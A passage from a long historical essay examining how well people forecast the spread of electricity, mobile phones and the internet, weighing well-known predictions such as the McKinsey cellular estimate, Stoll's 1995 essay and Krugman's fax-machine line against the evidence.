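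The crash followed within months. In August Brush's directors used the money from selling regional rights to pay shareholders a special dividend and themselves a bonus, and in December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans. Shares in Robert Hammond's company, Brush's most effective partner, fell from £12 in June to £3 at the end of the year. By the end of 1885, all but one of the firms that had bought rights from Brush had closed, and together they had returned less than 10 percent of their shareholders' cash.

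Many people later blamed the Electric Lighting Act, which Parliament passed in August 1882. The Act let private companies supply a town, but after 21 years the local authority could buy them out for the value of their equipment alone. A speaker in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard, said the bill was based on the 1879 committee's report. In July, the engineer Frederick Bramwell had warned in *Something more than the electric lighting bill* that the bill would be the beginning of the end for privately funded public works.

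Kennedy and Delargy (2020), in *Shorting the Future*, checked this explanation against share prices and found that neither the Act nor competition from gas had a perceptible effect on the course of the boom and crash. They blame short-sighted and self-serving decisions by Brush's managers. Fourteen private supply companies that local authorities bought before 1914 had earned an average return of 12.84 percent a year, so the terms that had frightened investors turned out well for many shareholders. But the Act did discourage some people from starting companies, and a wave of new ones followed when Parliament extended the term from 21 years to 42 in 1888.

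*Central-Station Electric Lighting*, a book from about that time, still expected electricity to recover its reputation. It counted £500,000 invested in the business and doubted that the surviving companies were worth a tenth of that, but thought that supplying whole districts from large power stations would be a safe and profitable investment.

### Direct or alternating current

Confidence in electricity did not tell an investor which system to back. Direct current flows one way, while alternating current repeatedly reverses. When a line with resistance r carries power P at voltage V, the current is P/V and the power lost as heat is roughly

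loss = (P/V)² × r.

Doubling the voltage used to send a given amount of power through a wire cuts the power lost in the wire to a quarter. In the 1880s a transformer could raise the voltage of alternating current to send it long distances, then lower it again for use in houses. Direct current had no equally simple device, but it could charge batteries and run the motors then available. Its supporters also thought its lower voltages were safer.

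Edison backed direct current and the manufacturer George Westinghouse backed alternating current. In the *North American Review* in 1889, Edison said he would like to ban alternating currents and called them "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". In Britain, the engineer R. E. B. Crompton favored direct current, while Sebastian de Ferranti designed a huge alternating-current station at Deptford. Also in 1889, a British government committee decided that alternating-current suppliers should face competition from direct-current suppliers in the same district. Kennedy and Delargy call this an egregious error caused by technological ignorance.

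Thomson, by then Lord Kelvin, also misjudged the contest. In 1893 he sent a telegram to the company building a power station at Niagara Falls, urging it to avoid the "gigantic mistake" of alternating current. The company chose alternating current within days. In 1879 Kelvin had foreseen that power would be sent long distances at very high voltage, but he opposed the system that soon made this practical.

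Neither side's position was absurd, since by the First World War engineers often used alternating current to generate and transmit power and direct current for local distribution and motors. Both sides also expected cities to want a great deal of electricity. Someone listening to them in 1890 could have learned that electricity would spread, but not whose equipment to buy.

### William Crookes in 1892

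The chemist and physicist William Crookes made one of the best forecasts of the period. In *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, published in the Fortnightly Review in February 1892, he predicted telegraphy "without wires, posts, cables, or any of our present costly appliances". He thought two friends would tune their instruments to the same wavelength and exchange messages in Morse code. Guglielmo Marconi applied for his first patent on wireless telegraphy four years later, and signals crossed the Atlantic in 1901.

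Crookes had good evidence for this, because Heinrich Hertz had produced radio waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s. Crookes imagined people using them to send private messages to others they knew. He did not foresee broadcasting, which later brought radio into most homes. In the same article he also hoped that electricity would improve crops, kill pests and even control the weather. His readers in 1892 saw the wireless telegraph, which would belong on a list of great predictions, alongside weather control, which could belong on a list of foolish ones.

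### From shafts to motors

Factories electrified much more slowly than the excitement of 1882 would suggest, and replacing steam with electricity was only part of the work.

1. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its motion to every machine. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them.
2. The simplest way to electrify was to replace the engine with a large motor and keep the shafts and belts.
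3. With "group drive", owners installed several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines.
4. With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. Owners could remove the overhead shafts, build lighter single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without stopping the rest.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) puts electric motors at less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) puts the electrified share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Electricity came to supply half of factory power about forty years after Edison's first practical lamp.

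The delay had good economic reasons. An owner with a working steam-powered factory would often have lost money by replacing it, and one who added motors to the old layout missed much of the benefit. Electricity from large power stations also became much cheaper after about 1914. In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start.

David and Wright found that manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

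Electricity was only part of the cause of the productivity gain. The First World War and then the immigration laws of the 1920s ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a new reason to get more from each worker just as electric motors made that easier. To predict the timing of the gain, someone in 1900 would have had to predict the war and the immigration laws as well as the motors.

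At least one engineer saw where much of the gain would come from. Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, wrote in the Journal of the Franklin Institute in 1901 that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. He considered this its most important advantage, ahead of any saving in power. Crocker was writing nearly two decades before the national surge, but he was describing results from factories that had already changed over. Reporting gains within the same floor space is also less than foreseeing that firms across the country would rebuild their factories around the motor.

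David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, wrote that people in 1900 "might well have said" that dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, were visible "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He made up this remark to compare electricity with computers and did not present it as a quotation from 1900, though it can give the impression that people at the time noticed the delay.

### How later accounts tell it

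Later writers often make electrification look more certain than it was. In an account for the History channel, Christopher Klein says that visitors from a gas company who saw the public demonstration at Edison's laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey, on New Year's Eve 1879 "realized with everyone else that they had just seen the light of the future". That may well be how the visitors felt, but many other informed people were unimpressed. The Engineer's *January 1880 Edison's electric light* shows that the British trade journal greeted news of the lamp with scorn the following month.

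History Today's *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry* states that all the discoveries and inventions needed for an electricity supply industry existed by 1880. This is true of a small lighting system, but the industry that later powered factories and cities over long distances also depended on practical transformers and alternating-current motors, which engineers developed during the 1880s. The article adds that politics and legislation affected how the industry grew.

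Britain's experience also shows how much depended on particular people. Britain had wealthy customers, strong science and the largest capital market in the world, yet it fell behind the United States and Germany. The directors of Brush, the best-funded company, drained it of cash. Siemens died unexpectedly in November 1883, just after completing an electric railway in the north of Ireland, and his brother Werner then moved the family's electrical engineering work to Berlin. Even someone who was sure in 1880 that electricity would spread had little reason to expect Britain to lag.

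The best-known story about foreseeing electricity has the weakest evidence. In it, a politician, usually William Gladstone, asks the physicist Michael Faraday what use his discovery is, and Faraday answers that one day the government will tax it. The earliest version usually cited is in the historian W. E. H. Lecky's introduction to the 1899 edition of his *Democracy and Liberty*. Lecky says he heard the story from a close friend of Faraday, whom he does not name. In his version, Faraday is explaining "an important new discovery in science", which Lecky does not identify as electricity, and replies that "there is every probability that you will soon be able to tax it".

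Faraday had died in 1867 and Gladstone in 1898, so neither could confirm or deny the story. In later versions the discovery is electricity, and in some Robert Peel replaces Gladstone. Faraday may have said something of the kind, but by the time the story was printed, power stations were already selling electricity in many cities.

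## Mobile phones, 1945 to 2000

In 1945 E. K. Jett, a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), predicted in the Saturday Evening Post that millions of citizens would soon be using "handie-talkies", hand-held two-way radios like those that soldiers had carried in the war. The FCC decides who may use which radio frequencies in the United States, and Jett promised that licensing "won't be difficult" and that the technology would take shape within months. The economist Thomas Hazlett recounts the prediction in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* (2017). The country did not have a million cellular subscribers until 1987.

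### Reusing the same channels

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, launched a mobile service in 1946. One powerful transmitter covered a whole city, so each call tied up a channel everywhere in it. Even the largest markets had at most 44 channels, and in 1976 AT&T's New York network had room for 545 subscribers. *Mobile phones*, a Fortune article by Leinster (1984), reports that at least 2,000 New Yorkers were still waiting for a mobile phone at the end of 1983.

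Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed dividing a city into small cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Cells a few miles apart can use the same channel for different calls because their signals are too weak to interfere. When a car crosses into the next cell, a computer moves the call to a new transmitter and a new channel. Suppose there are C channels, and a group of N neighboring cells has to share them out. A city of area A, with cells of area a, can then carry roughly

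calls at once = (C / N) × (A / a).

The area of a cell grows with the square of its radius, so cells with a radius of 1 mile allow a hundred times as many calls as cells with a radius of 10 miles. *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, which Davis wrote around 1987 with help from AT&T engineers, describes a plan to start with large cells and split them as customers arrived. Together with the extra channels AT&T wanted, the plan was expected to increase service a thousandfold.

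AT&T needed the FCC to grant it those channels, but the FCC preferred to give them to television. The FCC turned AT&T down in 1947, giving priority to services that were not "in the nature of convenience or luxury", and a second request in 1958 also failed. Many of the television channels stayed empty. The FCC had planned for 2,002 stations, but only 603 were broadcasting in 1962.

In 1970 the FCC finally reserved frequencies for cellular service, then spent twelve years on revisions, hearings and lawsuits. Broadcasters wanted to keep their spare channels, and small mobile-radio companies feared that AT&T would ruin them. The final order of 1982 allowed two competing systems in each market. The first American system opened in Chicago in October 1983, four years after one opened in Tokyo.

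### Phones in cars or in pockets

AT&T planned cellular mainly as a telephone for cars, while Motorola put more effort into phones that people could carry. Their trials reflected this difference. In Chicago, AT&T installed 2,000 mobile units for paying customers. In the Washington and Baltimore area, a smaller company using Motorola's equipment tested about 50 mobile units and 50 hand-held ones.

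Martin Cooper, a Motorola vice president, demonstrated a hand-held cellular phone in New York in 1973. In RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn’t* (1999), he recalled telling people that more than half of cellular phones would be portable within five years of the commercial launch. They laughed, he said, but "it happened a lot sooner than that". Cooper was recalling his own successful forecast a quarter of a century later, so his account needs evidence from the time to support it.

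In a 1984 article, Leinster described the new industry as "phones in cars", and the only portable on sale cost more than $4,000. Cooper told him portables would sell for as little as $1,000 within five years. Jerry Taylor, who ran the cellular business of the telephone company MCI, said the future belonged to portables and people would take their phones with them when they flew from New York to Washington. A decade later the cheapest portables cost less than $100, according to the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia. Cooper and Taylor picked the right product, but a reader in 1984 also had good reason to expect most phones to stay in cars.

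Motorola dominated the market for private radio systems, which taxi firms and police forces used, so it lobbied to reserve frequencies for them. It also fought AT&T over how to design a cellular network, an argument that Davis says turned out not to matter much. Motorola made the first hand-held cellular call, but its lobbying and the dispute with AT&T helped to delay the networks such phones needed. By 2006 it was selling more than 200 million phones a year.

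### American forecasts

RCR Wireless, a trade publication, wrote in 1999 that forecasters had underestimated the American market twice. In 1993, industry watchers joked about the low forecasts of the early 1980s while publishing new ones that were also much too low. These forecasts can be checked against subscriber counts, mostly from the FCC's first annual report on mobile services, *Implementation of Section 6002(B) of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993* (1995).

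| Forecast for the United States | When made | Actual subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million by 1990 (many early estimates) | Early 1980s | 5.3 million at the end of 1990 |
| 25 million by 1997 (analysts) | 1993 | 25 million by February 1995 |
| About 54 million by 2000 (FCC) | 1994 | Over 60 million by February 1999 |
| About 86 million by 2000 (Paul Kagan Associates) | Late 1995 | 97 to 109 million in 2000 |

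The two figures for 2000 probably come from different months. Kagan's total combines its forecasts for cellular and two newer kinds of mobile voice service. By late 1995 Kagan had a dozen years of growth to study, and its forecast was by far the closest.

Forecasts a few months ahead were much more accurate. A 1986 survey of 27 systems found that after six months the systems had 14 percent more subscribers than their operators had forecast. In one group of medium-sized markets, operators had forecast slightly too many. Errors of that size are normal in business. The large errors came from misjudging how long the growth would last.

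Extrapolating the recent trend would have produced a forecast that was far too high. The number of American subscribers grew by about 50 percent in 1994, to 24.1 million. Six more years at that rate would have produced 275 million subscribers in 2000, close to the entire population. The FCC's forecast of 54 million implied growth of about 14 percent a year from the end of 1994. Growth did slow, but far less than forecasters expected, averaging about 29 percent a year.

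Even the current state of the market could be hard to judge. A 1993 Wired article, held in Elon University's collection of old predictions, called mobile communications a suffering business and reported that car-phone sales had leveled off well below expectations. American cellular subscriptions rose by 45 percent that year. The article may have been right about car phones, since customers were starting to choose portables, but it misjudged the wider market.

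### Forecasts for Europe and the world

*Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) compared forecasts from the trade press of 1991 and 1992 with what had happened by 1995. Kelly was an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In the table, GSM is the digital standard that European countries adopted together.

| Forecast, 1991–92 | Forecaster | Outcome by 1995 |
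|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million GSM subscribers in Europe by 1995 | BIS Strategic Decisions | Over 7 million by mid-1995 |
| 11.5 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | EMCI | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| 16 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | ETCO | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| 20 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | PA Consulting | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
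| 100 million cellular subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Motorola | Probably over 75 million by the end of 1995 |
| Growth of 15 percent a year | Economic Services | 48.8 percent a year worldwide, 1991–95 |

Growth of 15 percent a year multiplies a market by about 1.7 over four years, while growth of 48.8 percent multiplies it by 4.9. Kelly does not explain how he chose the forecasts, and he was arguing that his profession had spent a decade "getting it wrong". But he counted himself among the forecasters he criticized, and Motorola had strong commercial reasons to be optimistic.

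Kelly thought many forecasters had gone wrong by expecting a standard S-curve. Mobile growth instead slowed and then picked up again from early 1993, for reasons that varied by country. New Zealand switched to digital networks, Hong Kong relieved a shortage of frequencies, and the Philippines licensed new companies that cut prices. In Japan, the government deregulated handset sales in 1994 and new competitors entered in 1995, when subscriptions rose from 4.3 million to 8.05 million. An analyst forecasting the Japanese market in 1991 would have had to predict government policy as well as demand.

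The next set of forecasts was also too low. Kelly listed five from 1995 for the number of subscribers worldwide in 2000, ranging from Motorola's 200 million to Ericsson's 350 million. According to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, a look back at the news of early 2001, manufacturers sold 412.7 million handsets in 2000. Some of those replaced older phones, but many people were still using phones they had bought earlier.

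### The McKinsey story

In the best-known forecast about mobile phones, the consulting firm McKinsey supposedly told AT&T to expect 900,000 users by 2000. Hazlett dates the forecast to 1980 and puts the actual number at more than 109 million. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the same date and adds that McKinsey thought the technology was not worth pursuing. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, turns it into a forecast for the whole world. Its headline also makes the forecast about smartphones, which nobody was selling in the early 1980s.

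Older accounts do not name McKinsey. The story dates back at least to George Calhoun's 1988 book *Digital Cellular Radio*. Shaw's article *Wireless Communications and Technology Substitution*, from about 1996, cites the book for the claim that AT&T and the FCC both predicted in the early 1980s that fewer than a million Americans would pay for wireless calls. The number 900,000 had appeared by August 1993, in the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion*. The article attributes the number to an unnamed consultant, says it covered only the United States, and reports that the study "apparently" persuaded AT&T's executives to play down cellular.

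Other accounts name AT&T as the forecaster. Sheth and Sisodia, writing about a year after the Los Angeles Times, credit Bell Laboratories with the 900,000 figure. Jeffrey Covell's *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, a company history, traces it to a document AT&T filed with the FCC. Craig McCaw, who owned a cable-television business, found the document in 1981. According to *Wayne Perry* (2004), notes on a talk by one of McCaw's colleagues, AT&T expected "up to 1 million" subscribers by 2000.

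These versions could all be true if McKinsey produced the number and AT&T then used it in its filing. The newsletter lists some of McKinsey's supposed reasons, such as bulky handsets and poor battery life, and cites the firm's website, but the newsletter was written decades after the forecast. AT&T, or someone working for it, probably forecast a little under a million American subscribers. The evidence that McKinsey was responsible is weaker, and the worldwide version is almost certainly a mistake.

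The date of the forecast may also have changed in the retelling. Forecasts of just under a million subscribers were common in the early 1980s, but they were usually for 1990. Quoting only the 900,000 figure also leaves out more optimistic forecasts from the same period. Davis reports that when companies first applied for licenses in 1982, the conventional estimate of the potential market was 2 percent of the population, based on AT&T's own trial in Chicago. That would have been about 4.6 million people, five times the famous figure. In April 1981, Business Week had published an article called "The boom ahead in cellular radio."

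In 1979 AT&T offered to build 35 cellular systems covering 70 cities, and its subsidiary won the first licenses in 1982. It lost the business in January 1984, when an antitrust settlement split off its local telephone companies and classified cellular as a local service. The usual account, that AT&T abandoned cellular because of the forecast, is therefore at best partly true. A low forecast may have made AT&T less willing to fight for cellular, but it did not cause the breakup.

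In Covell's account, McCaw saw the same estimate of 900,000 as an opportunity. His cable company had revenue of only $5 million a year, and licenses then cost about $4.50 for each person in the area they covered. He used AT&T's data to convince banks that the licenses were worth more. The estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, but it was still high enough to justify his first investment. By 1989 he was paying $350 per person, and in 1993 AT&T agreed to buy his company for $12.6 billion.

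### Cordless phones, satellites and 3G

Forecasters were far too optimistic about some other wireless products. In the 2011 article *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE*, the telecoms analyst Mallinson recalls that many overestimated the cordless standards CT-2 and DECT by orders of magnitude. CT-2 handsets let people make calls within range of public base stations, without the cost of a full cellular network. According to Kelly, the service failed in Britain but did well in Hong Kong and Singapore, so even an investor who judged the technology correctly would not have known from that where it would sell.

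Mallinson also explains why such mistakes are hard to find. Equipment makers complained at once when analysts published low forecasts, but by the time a high forecast had failed, most people had forgotten it. Underestimates may therefore be overrepresented in records of the industry's errors, such as Kelly's list, which has no forecast that proved too high.

People had similar hopes for satellite phones. In 1984 the co-founder of Mobile Satellite Corp. told Leinster that he expected to have a system working by 1988 for "a few hundred million" dollars. The FCC wrote in 1995 that the satellite systems it had just licensed might greatly increase the availability of mobile service, but Kelly called their likely success an unknown. Iridium, the most prominent of them, began commercial service in late 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. By then, cellular networks had spread to many of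 the places where its customers would have needed a satellite.

The most expensive misjudgment came in 2000, when European phone companies bid for government licenses to run third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry much more data. They paid about £22.5 billion in Britain and about €50 billion in Germany, shortly before the wider collapse in telecoms investment. Mallinson thinks they paid too much. In his experience, forecasters in fast-growing markets tend to underestimate how many people will buy something and overestimate how much each will pay. The American cellular market fits this pattern. Sheth and Sisodia report that the average customer brought in $197 a month in 1985 and about $70 a decade later.

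### Could cellphones have come forty years earlier?

Hazlett's title suggests that the technology was ready in the 1940s and that only the FCC stood in the way. He is persuasive about the later part of the delay. He cites a 1991 study by National Economic Research Associates, which concluded that American systems could have been running in 1973 if the FCC had started issuing licenses right after its 1970 decision. The design AT&T submitted in 1971 was also quite similar to the one companies eventually built.

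The other three decades of delay are harder to defend. According to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, the 1947 proposal already involved small coverage areas, but mainly so that phones could use less power. Engineers were discussing channel reuse by about 1958. They needed computer-controlled switching to locate cars and pass calls between cells, and integrated circuits to make complex radios small and cheap. Both became available around the time of the FCC's 1968 inquiry or later. An earlier allocation might have encouraged faster research, but a working network in the 1940s would have required parts that did not exist. The evidence supports a delay of about ten years.

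Hazlett criticizes the FCC's system of allocating frequencies because it needed foresight that nobody had. He does not claim that anyone foresaw the demand, and he writes that private companies "were not all-seeing either". The FCC likewise stated in its 1995 report that when it set the rules in 1981, "no one predicted that the service would be as popular as it has become". Probably no one did predict the number of users, although Jett had spoken of millions long before.

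### The device and the demand

People described the portable phone decades before they could buy one, and some also foresaw what it would be used for. Taylor's traveler with a phone in 1984 is close to the change that *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* presents as most important, the shift from calling whoever was in a car to calling a particular person, wherever that person is. Forecasters had much more trouble predicting how many people would want such a phone, how soon, and at what price.

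Demand became easier to predict once about a tenth of Americans had a mobile phone. Shaw used a rule of thumb that a product takes about as long to go from 10 to 90 percent of its market as it took to reach the first 10 percent. Cellular had taken roughly a decade to reach 10 percent, so he expected nine out of ten eligible consumers to have a wireless device between 2006 and 2010, or by 2012 at the latest. By 2012 the United States had 326 million cellular subscriptions, more than one per resident. Some people had several subscriptions, but Shaw's forecast was close. Modis had used the same family of curves and been wrong about the internet.

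Covello's memory of smartphone presentations belongs to this later period. By the early 2000s, about 100 million Americans already had mobile phones, so the industry no longer had to guess whether people wanted them, but its plans to put the internet on phones were still in trouble. In 1994 the writer Bill Eager had predicted that American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000 (also in Elon University's collection). The Spectator (2000) called phones that used WAP, an early system for showing simple web pages, "a disaster", because the screens were too small, the connection was too slow and there was nothing to do online. Covello may well have seen an accurate roadmap for the smartphone, but his fellow listeners had good reason to doubt it, given the phones then on sale.

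## The internet, 1980 to 2002

As with the portable phone, people described something like the internet decades before the public could use it. In 1968 about a thousand people shared the leading interactive computers in the United States, and the Defense Department was planning to link 14 such machines in a network that became the Arpanet. That April, *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) predicted a "network of networks" whose users would form communities based on common interests instead of location. Licklider and Taylor thought people would seldom make a telephone call or a purely business trip. Both men had directed the Pentagon's funding of computer research, so they were partly describing their own plans.

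They estimated that an hour online would cost $16. A day trip from Boston to Washington cost about the same for each working hour, once they counted the fares and the traveler's time. Processing was the most expensive item, at $5 an hour, but its price had been halving at least every two years. In six years it would fall to about

$5 × (1/2)³ = 63 cents.

Licklider and Taylor worried more about transmission, because its price was falling slowly, and about terminals. Companies would not mass-produce cheap terminals without a mass market, which itself depended on cheap terminals. They still thought networks might reach a useful size in six years "if everyone got onto the bandwagon". The general public took about 25 years to join. Licklider and Taylor also believed such systems could not be developed on small machines, but most people eventually joined from personal computers.

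Even the Arpanet's planners misjudged how people would use it. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth* that they did not consider e-mail a necessary feature, yet it was the network's most important use for two decades.

### Videotex

By 1982 many people expected home information services to arrive through videotex, which sent pages of text to a screen over a telephone line or cable. The National Science Foundation paid the Institute for the Future, a private research organization in California, $250,000 to study it. The Institute estimated that 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a news report relayed by the mailing list HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982). Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) gives the same study's forecast that homes with two-way cable television would rise from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million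 by 1990.

The Institute's researchers expected people to work and shop from home and to form friendships around shared interests and skills instead of age and social class. They also thought videotex might end the two-party system, with networks of voters backing "maybe hundreds" of slates. Walton (1982) reported that they thought public education could change dramatically within 20 years, and that the back-to-basics movement in schools might be the first stage of resistance.

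A Commerce Department survey in August 2000 found internet access in 41.5 percent of American households. The Institute's forecast was one of the best technology forecasts of its time if judged only on the number of homes with a two-way information service. But those homes were using the internet, not videotex, which had failed in the United States. Anyone who invested in videotex because of the forecast would probably have lost money.

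Within days of the news report, Lauren Weinstein, a network user at UCLA, had explained why videotex might fail. He wrote that advertisers wanted better displays than text screens could offer and that many users would be unwilling to tie up their only phone line. A similar service already running in Britain had mostly business customers. Most trials had also given the service away. Weinstein had three such services at home for free and doubted that he would pay for them if he were an average consumer. The American telecommunications agency NTIA was also unsure which services anyone could sell to homes or offices.

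Weinstein understood the product better than the Institute, which made the better estimate of how many homes would eventually want something like it. Neither named the network that would supply the product, although the Arpanet was more than ten years old and Weinstein sent his message over it.

### Four thousand predictions

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is the largest collection of forecasts from the years just before the internet became popular. It holds more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people, all from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. They spent a month identifying 200 "Internet personalities" of the period, then eight months searching for those names in books, newspapers, magazines and web pages. They also recorded any other predictions they found.

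Elon University acknowledges that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. Many of the other statements reached the database through reporters, who may have misquoted the speakers. A less visible bias arises because the students looked for people who had something to say about the internet, which leaves out, for example, a telephone executive who never thought about it in 1992. The database is good evidence of the range of opinion among people who were paying attention, but it can't show what share of all informed people saw the internet coming.

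Its makers did not mark the predictions right or wrong, because in 2003 they thought it was too soon to judge most of them. Elon later scored a different set of forecasts, about 2020. Anyone who wants a success rate has to calculate it themselves, and many entries are hard to score. Good examples are the 1995 predictions of the astronomer Clifford Stoll, one of the internet's best-known critics, several of which appear in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*.

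| Stoll's prediction in 1995 | Verdict today |
|---|---|
| No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | Right |
| People working from home will not replace offices | Right for 25 years, and only half right since the pandemic of 2020 |
| Extra capacity will not end congestion, because people will send larger files | Half right: files grew enormously, but capacity mostly kept up |
| Within ten years someone will find a way to charge for information online, which will make it easier to separate good from bad | Half right: some publishers did charge, but sorting good from bad stayed hard |
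| The telephone will not merge with the computer | Wrong |
| Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, will be obsolete within a decade | Wrong |

Stoll usually expected too little change, but he expected too much with Ethernet. His predictions are weak evidence of how accurate the other 999 or so people in the database were.

### Stoll's case against the hype

Stoll's most famous piece is a February 1995 Newsweek essay subtitled "Why cyberspace isn't, and will never be, nirvana". He had been online for two decades and had once tracked down a hacker working for the KGB. He was replying to people who said that networks would make shops obsolete, replace teachers and make government more democratic. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the whole essay.

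Stoll based much of his argument on things he had tried or seen. He searched the web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and spent 15 minutes on three useless files, one of them a biography by an eighth grader. A candidate in Westchester County, New York, had put all his position papers online, and fewer than 30 voters had looked at them. Stoll also doubted online shopping because his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, there was no trustworthy way to send money, and a network had no salespeople.

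The first two objections to online shopping described conditions in 1995 that engineers and customers could change, and soon did. The third was a claim about what shoppers need, and it was wrong for books and airline tickets. Stoll wrote "Uh, sure" to mock Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

Some of Clifford Stoll's complaints were sound. He described an online world full of harassment and anonymous threats, with no editors to separate good information from bad, and wrote that "When most everyone shouts, few listen." The Houston Press later called this perhaps his most incisive point. But The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) points out, in reply to his defenders, that he was mostly describing what he saw in 1995. He was also at least partly right about the visionaries, since most retail spending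 in the United States still happens in physical shops.

### Gates and Metcalfe

On 26 May 1995, three months after Stoll's essay, Gates took almost the opposite view in a memo to his senior staff, *The Internet Tidal Wave*. He called the internet the most important development since the IBM personal computer and admitted that he had gone through "several stages of increasing my views" of its importance (quoted on Seenthis). The memo was private until the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, so Gates had little reason to exaggerate for the public. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 26th*, he had realized that Microsoft had underestimated the internet. Gates ran the world's leading software company and had good reason to watch for such a change, but he gave the internet top priority only when millions of people were already online.

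In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted in the trade weekly InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He gave 11 reasons. One, which Elon University records in full, was that the network could not cope with overloads. Traffic after the O. J. Simpson verdict had just choked it. Customers paid a flat rate, so extra traffic brought in no extra money for new capacity.

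Metcalfe had given a deadline, so people could hold him to his prediction. In April 1997 he ate his column in front of an audience of about 1,000. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, a message to network engineers, Metcalfe (1997) apologized for being wrong but added, "I stand by my story." He explained that he would have counted a single outage with a billion lost user-hours as a collapse. The worst outage of 1996, at the online service AOL in August, had resulted in 118 million.

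Metcalfe had identified a real capacity shortage, but it slowed the internet's growth instead of causing the collapse he predicted. In 2010 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who had studied internet traffic at AT&T, asked veteran network engineers what they remembered of the period. Odlyzko concluded from their answers that traffic growth slowed sharply in 1997 partly because equipment makers could not supply what the networks needed.

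### Krugman and the fax machine

The economist Paul Krugman's June 1998 forecast is harder to excuse, because he made it three years after the web became popular. He wrote that by 2005 or so it would become clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". People usually quote this line without the rest of the article, *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), which argued from the record of an earlier forecaster, Herman Kahn.

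In 1967 Kahn listed 100 innovations he thought very likely by 2000. By Krugman's count, only about a third had happened. Kahn had expected undersea cities and housecleaning robots, but also pocket phones, and home computers that people would use to search for information and communicate. Krugman could not think of an important technology since 1967 that Kahn had missed. If Krugman's count is fair, Kahn was badly calibrated, since far more than a third of "very likely" events should happen.

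Krugman was sensible to discount exciting forecasts after seeing Kahn's record. But he noted that Kahn's successes were mainly in information processing, and then applied the lesson of Kahn's failures to the internet, which belonged to that same field.

Krugman's other argument concerned "Metcalfe's law", the idea that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. A network of n people has

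n(n − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so ten times as many users means about a hundred times as many possible connections. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other!" Suppose each person wants to talk to only 50 others. The useful connections then number at most 25n, and ten times as many users means only ten times as many of them. His objection to the formula was reasonable, but it gave little reason to expect people to stop joining. Many of them also went online to shop or to read what strangers had written.

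The fax comparison was one of six forecasts in the article. Krugman also predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation would probably exceed 3 percent in 1999, but neither happened. He was right that oil or food prices would rise sharply within 20 years, as both did in 2008.

Other economists disagreed with Krugman at the time. Nine months earlier, David Henderson had argued in the same magazine, Red Herring, that computers were already raising productivity and that official statistics were missing it. Henderson quotes his article in a post for Econlib (2014) and reports that Krugman has since admitted he greatly underestimated the economic impact of information technology. In May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether Cisco, which made network equipment, was not already worth more on the stock market than the world's whole fax industry.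 Hanson (2000) replied in *Krugman critiques Dow 36K* that he had winced at Krugman's line. Bostrom and Hanson were right about the internet, but Cisco's share price was poor evidence, because the shares lost most of their value over the next two years.

Krugman later misremembered where his forecast had appeared. In 2013 he said it came from a playful article for the New York Times Magazine, written as if from 2098. Snopes found no such line in that article and traced the quotation to Red Herring. Krugman replied that he must have written the Red Herring piece quickly and later confused the two articles.

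### Doubling every 100 days

Much of the telecommunications industry was overestimating the internet at the time Krugman was underestimating it. In April 1998 a Commerce Department paper claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The department attributed the estimate to UUNet, a large network operator owned by the phone company WorldCom. Accounts of the evidence behind the estimate differ. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010) traces it to a paper by the software company Inktomi, while TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) reports a footnote citing a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm J. D. Power.

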